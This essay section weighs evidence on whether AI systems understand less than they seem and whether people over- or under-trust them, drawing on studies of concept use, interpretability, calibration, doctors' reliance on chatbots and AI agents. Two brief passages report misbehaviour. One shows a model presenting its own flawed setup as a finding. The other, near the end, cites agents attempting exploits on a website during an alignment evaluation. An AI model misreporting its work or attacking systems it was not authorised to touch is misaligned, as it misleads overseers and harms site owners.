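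The same month, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is some evidence for the first step in Bostrom's argument, but it comes from one company, which redacted most of what METR found most informative. AI that speeds up human researchers is also still well short of AI that designs its successors alone.

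These facts are stronger evidence of competence than of comprehension. Dennett told Living on Earth that his model of comprehension was a person who leaves school able to explain what their competence consists of. A proof explains why a theorem is true, so a system that finds one comes closer to this standard than Watson did. But a machine can also reach a valid proof through a long series of steps, none of which requires understanding, as Turing showed for arithmetic.

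Epoch AI, a research group, found clearer signs of limited understanding in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). The group gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. They showed little of the "hypothesis-testing curiosity" that Dennett reserved for humans. Superintelligence, which has to exceed people in practically every domain, had therefore not arrived.

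Dennett was therefore closer to the truth about comprehension than about competence. This supports his warning, because anyone who hears that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis may assume that today's models can also judge research well, and Epoch AI's tests suggest they can't yet do so reliably. It gives much less support to his ranking of the two dangers, because Chalmers and Bostrom based their fears on what machines can do.

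## Evidence on whether people overrate and over-trust AI

Critics of AI hype like Dennett's distinction between competence and comprehension because it lets them admire what a new model can do while denying that it understands anything. Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, an article in The Conversation used the distinction against people who credited the model with creativity and reasoning. It argued that GPT-4 had more "competence" than earlier models but still no "comprehension", only pattern matching. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* asks readers to imagine a persuasive doctor who turns out to have encountered millions of patient reports but never a body.

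Neither article shows that GPT-4 had no understanding, and a doctor trained on reports might still diagnose well. But researchers can test three claims in Dennett's warning: that AI systems understand less than they seem to, that people overrate them, and that people give them too much authority.

### How much the systems understand

Teachers can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this works for a language model only if its misunderstandings resemble ours. If they don't, the model can pass the test without understanding the concept. The title refers to Potemkin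 villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example of it, and misjudged whether a given example fit the concept about 27% of the time. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

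These models could explain a concept without being able to use it. This reverses Dennett's usual example of the Oak Ridge workers, who could do their job without being able to explain it. Dennett took the ability to explain one's own skill as a sign of comprehension, but it seems to be a weak sign in language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues argued from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but they did not measure how people perform on the same tasks. Many economics students can define Pareto optimality but fail to recognize it, so a human comparison might have made the gap look smaller.

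The models are also old, so their failure rates may not apply to the models of 2026. In another test, the researchers asked each model for an example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate query, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was almost as consistent, but it still failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. By 2025, newer training methods had fixed much of the inconsistency but not the failures in using concepts.

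Researchers can also look inside a model instead of judging it by its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represented Texas internally, then used that representation to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorized the sentence would not respond this way. Claude also planned its rhymes, activating candidate words for the end of a line before it began writing it.

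This is good evidence of some real understanding, though the researchers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that Claude added two-digit numbers by two parallel routes, one that estimated the size of the total and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it incorrectly described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People are often wrong about their own thinking too, so this mistake is stronger evidence against full comprehension than against any comprehension at all. These results fit more easily with Dennett's view that comprehension comes in degrees than with The Conversation's flat denial.

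Tests on real work reveal other limits. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models for Epoch AI by the standards the group applies to its own staff. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, whereas someone who understood the experiment would have suspected the setup.

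In Epoch AI's November test, no model met the staff standard on any task. Hong found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A manager who relied on the index would have missed this 17-point difference in actual work.

The failure of every model on every task is less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models can do will keep showing failures. The October results also mostly measure competence, which is improving quickly.

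### Whether people overrate them

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely it was that a model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how accurate the answers were.

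People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

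Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. In the multiple-choice experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it.

How far people overestimated the models depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants used to seeing chatbots do better would guess too high. This matters less for the results in the table, because someone can expect too much of a model overall and still notice which of its answers are weaker. The three models are also long out of date. Newer ones make fewer errors, which leaves less room for overestimation, but people may find rare errors harder to catch.

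Steyvers and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to match the wording of the explanations to the models' confidence, so that doubtful answers began with a phrase like "I am not sure". People then judged the answers more accurately. This is a small version of Dennett's call for companies to disclose their systems' gaps. The remedy works only if someone can find out when the model is unsure, and asking the model may not be enough. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that researchers asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and forecasting football games. Both the people and the models tended to be overconfident.

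Judging whether an answer is correct means judging competence, while Dennett's warning is about comprehension. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan came closer to his point in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 predictions, across 79 tasks, of how people who had seen one answer expected performance to carry over to other questions. People tend to assume that a model that is good at one thing will also be good at whatever a person with that skill would be good at. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a smaller one on the questions people choose to give it, because its good answers encourage people to trust it with questions it gets wrong.

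This is close to the missing step in Dennett's sentence, where people go from overrating a tool's understanding to giving it work beyond its competence. It also supports his view that a more impressive tool can be more dangerous. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and a model with fewer unexpected gaps in its abilities would mislead people less often.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on Dennett's writing. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each without picking the best. They recruited 425 participants, including 25 experts on Dennett's work. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) reports that the experts picked Dennett's answer out of the five 51% of the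 time. Readers of philosophy blogs managed 48%, and guessing would give 20%. Ordinary participants did little better than chance at telling GPT-3's answers from a human philosopher's.

The experiment showed that even GPT-3 could copy a philosopher's manner well enough to confuse people who knew his work, which is relevant to Dennett's later fear of counterfeit people. It did not show that anyone overrated GPT-3, because the experts knew that a machine had written four of the five answers, and they did not have to credit it with understanding or take its advice. They also could not ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed the model.

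Even a chance to ask questions may not help people judge an AI much better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), people who chatted for five minutes judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA, which Weizenbaum wrote nearly sixty years earlier, 22% of the time. A five-minute chat is the kind of weakened test that Dennett complained about in 1985, and passing it is mainly evidence of conversational skill.

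### Whether people accept bad advice

Someone can overrate a chatbot without acting on what it says. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors would act on bad advice. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given only correct advice.

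The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even trained doctors. It does not show how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers put errors in half of the cases, far more than a good model would make. It also does not show why the doctors followed the advice. They may have thought ChatGPT understood the cases, or they may have been short of time.

Court cases sometimes show why people over-trust AI. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge that he had not realized it could make up cases, and that he had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real. He had overrated the tool and let it settle a question he was supposed to check, which is almost exactly what Dennett described. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving material invented by AI had passed 500 entries by November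 2025. Many came from people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation.

The count shows that the problem persisted long after the first case made headlines. It doesn't measure how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many fabrications courts miss. The count would also grow if many more people used AI, even if each became more careful.

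### Whether doctors lose their skills

Dennett's 2015 condition that people keep their own skills is harder to test, because skills usually fade slowly. The best-known attempt is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centers in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

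A loss of skill could explain the fall, but the study was observational, so it cannot show that AI was the cause. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. That could be because the patients differed, or because the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill.

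The study is about doctors' competence, so better AI doesn't make it obsolete. If anything, a more reliable tool would give doctors less reason to stay alert. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months, then tested them all without it, would provide much clearer evidence.

### Good advice that people reject

People also trust machines too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

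The doctors had access to GPT-4, which was better at diagnosis than they were, but got little benefit from it. This is strong evidence against the view that people always defer to machines. By Dennett's standard for diagnosis, the doctors gave GPT-4 too little authority. However, someone had already gathered the facts of each case and written them up, which is much of a doctor's work. The finding concerns competence at a narrow task, where newer models have probably widened their lead over doctors.

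People's reluctance to rely on algorithms predates chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

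Overtrust and undertrust can have the same cause. Someone who can't tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, for example, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

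This makes Dennett's remedy of ridicule seem too indiscriminate. If people trusted all machine answers less, they would accept fewer wrong ones but also reject more right ones. Telling people where a tool tends to fail is more promising, but they also need to know what to do instead of relying on it. In the multiple-choice experiments, wording that reflected the model's uncertainty helped participants notice likely errors but did not help them choose better answers, because they didn't know enough about the subjects. Dennett's other condition, that people keep their own skills, therefore matters even when a machine's answers accurately reflect its uncertainty.

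### Agents that act for their users

In most of these experiments, a person could reject each piece of advice, but AI agents can remove that step. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects.

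Connecting an AI agent to one's accounts is the clearest present form of ceded authority. Once the user decides to connect an account, the agent makes many smaller decisions that the user may never see. If an agent answers someone's routine email well for a month, the user may then let it pay bills too, but its success with email is little evidence that it would recognize a fraudulent invoice.

A user can limit the risk by connecting fewer accounts, and an agent may be competent at many errands. The trials of doctors don't show how well people set those limits, because they tested how people use advice on single cases. A competent agent can also be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about AI agents that attempted exploits on the group's website while an outside party was evaluating their alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend. A user could judge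 such an agent's abilities correctly and still be wrong to give it access.
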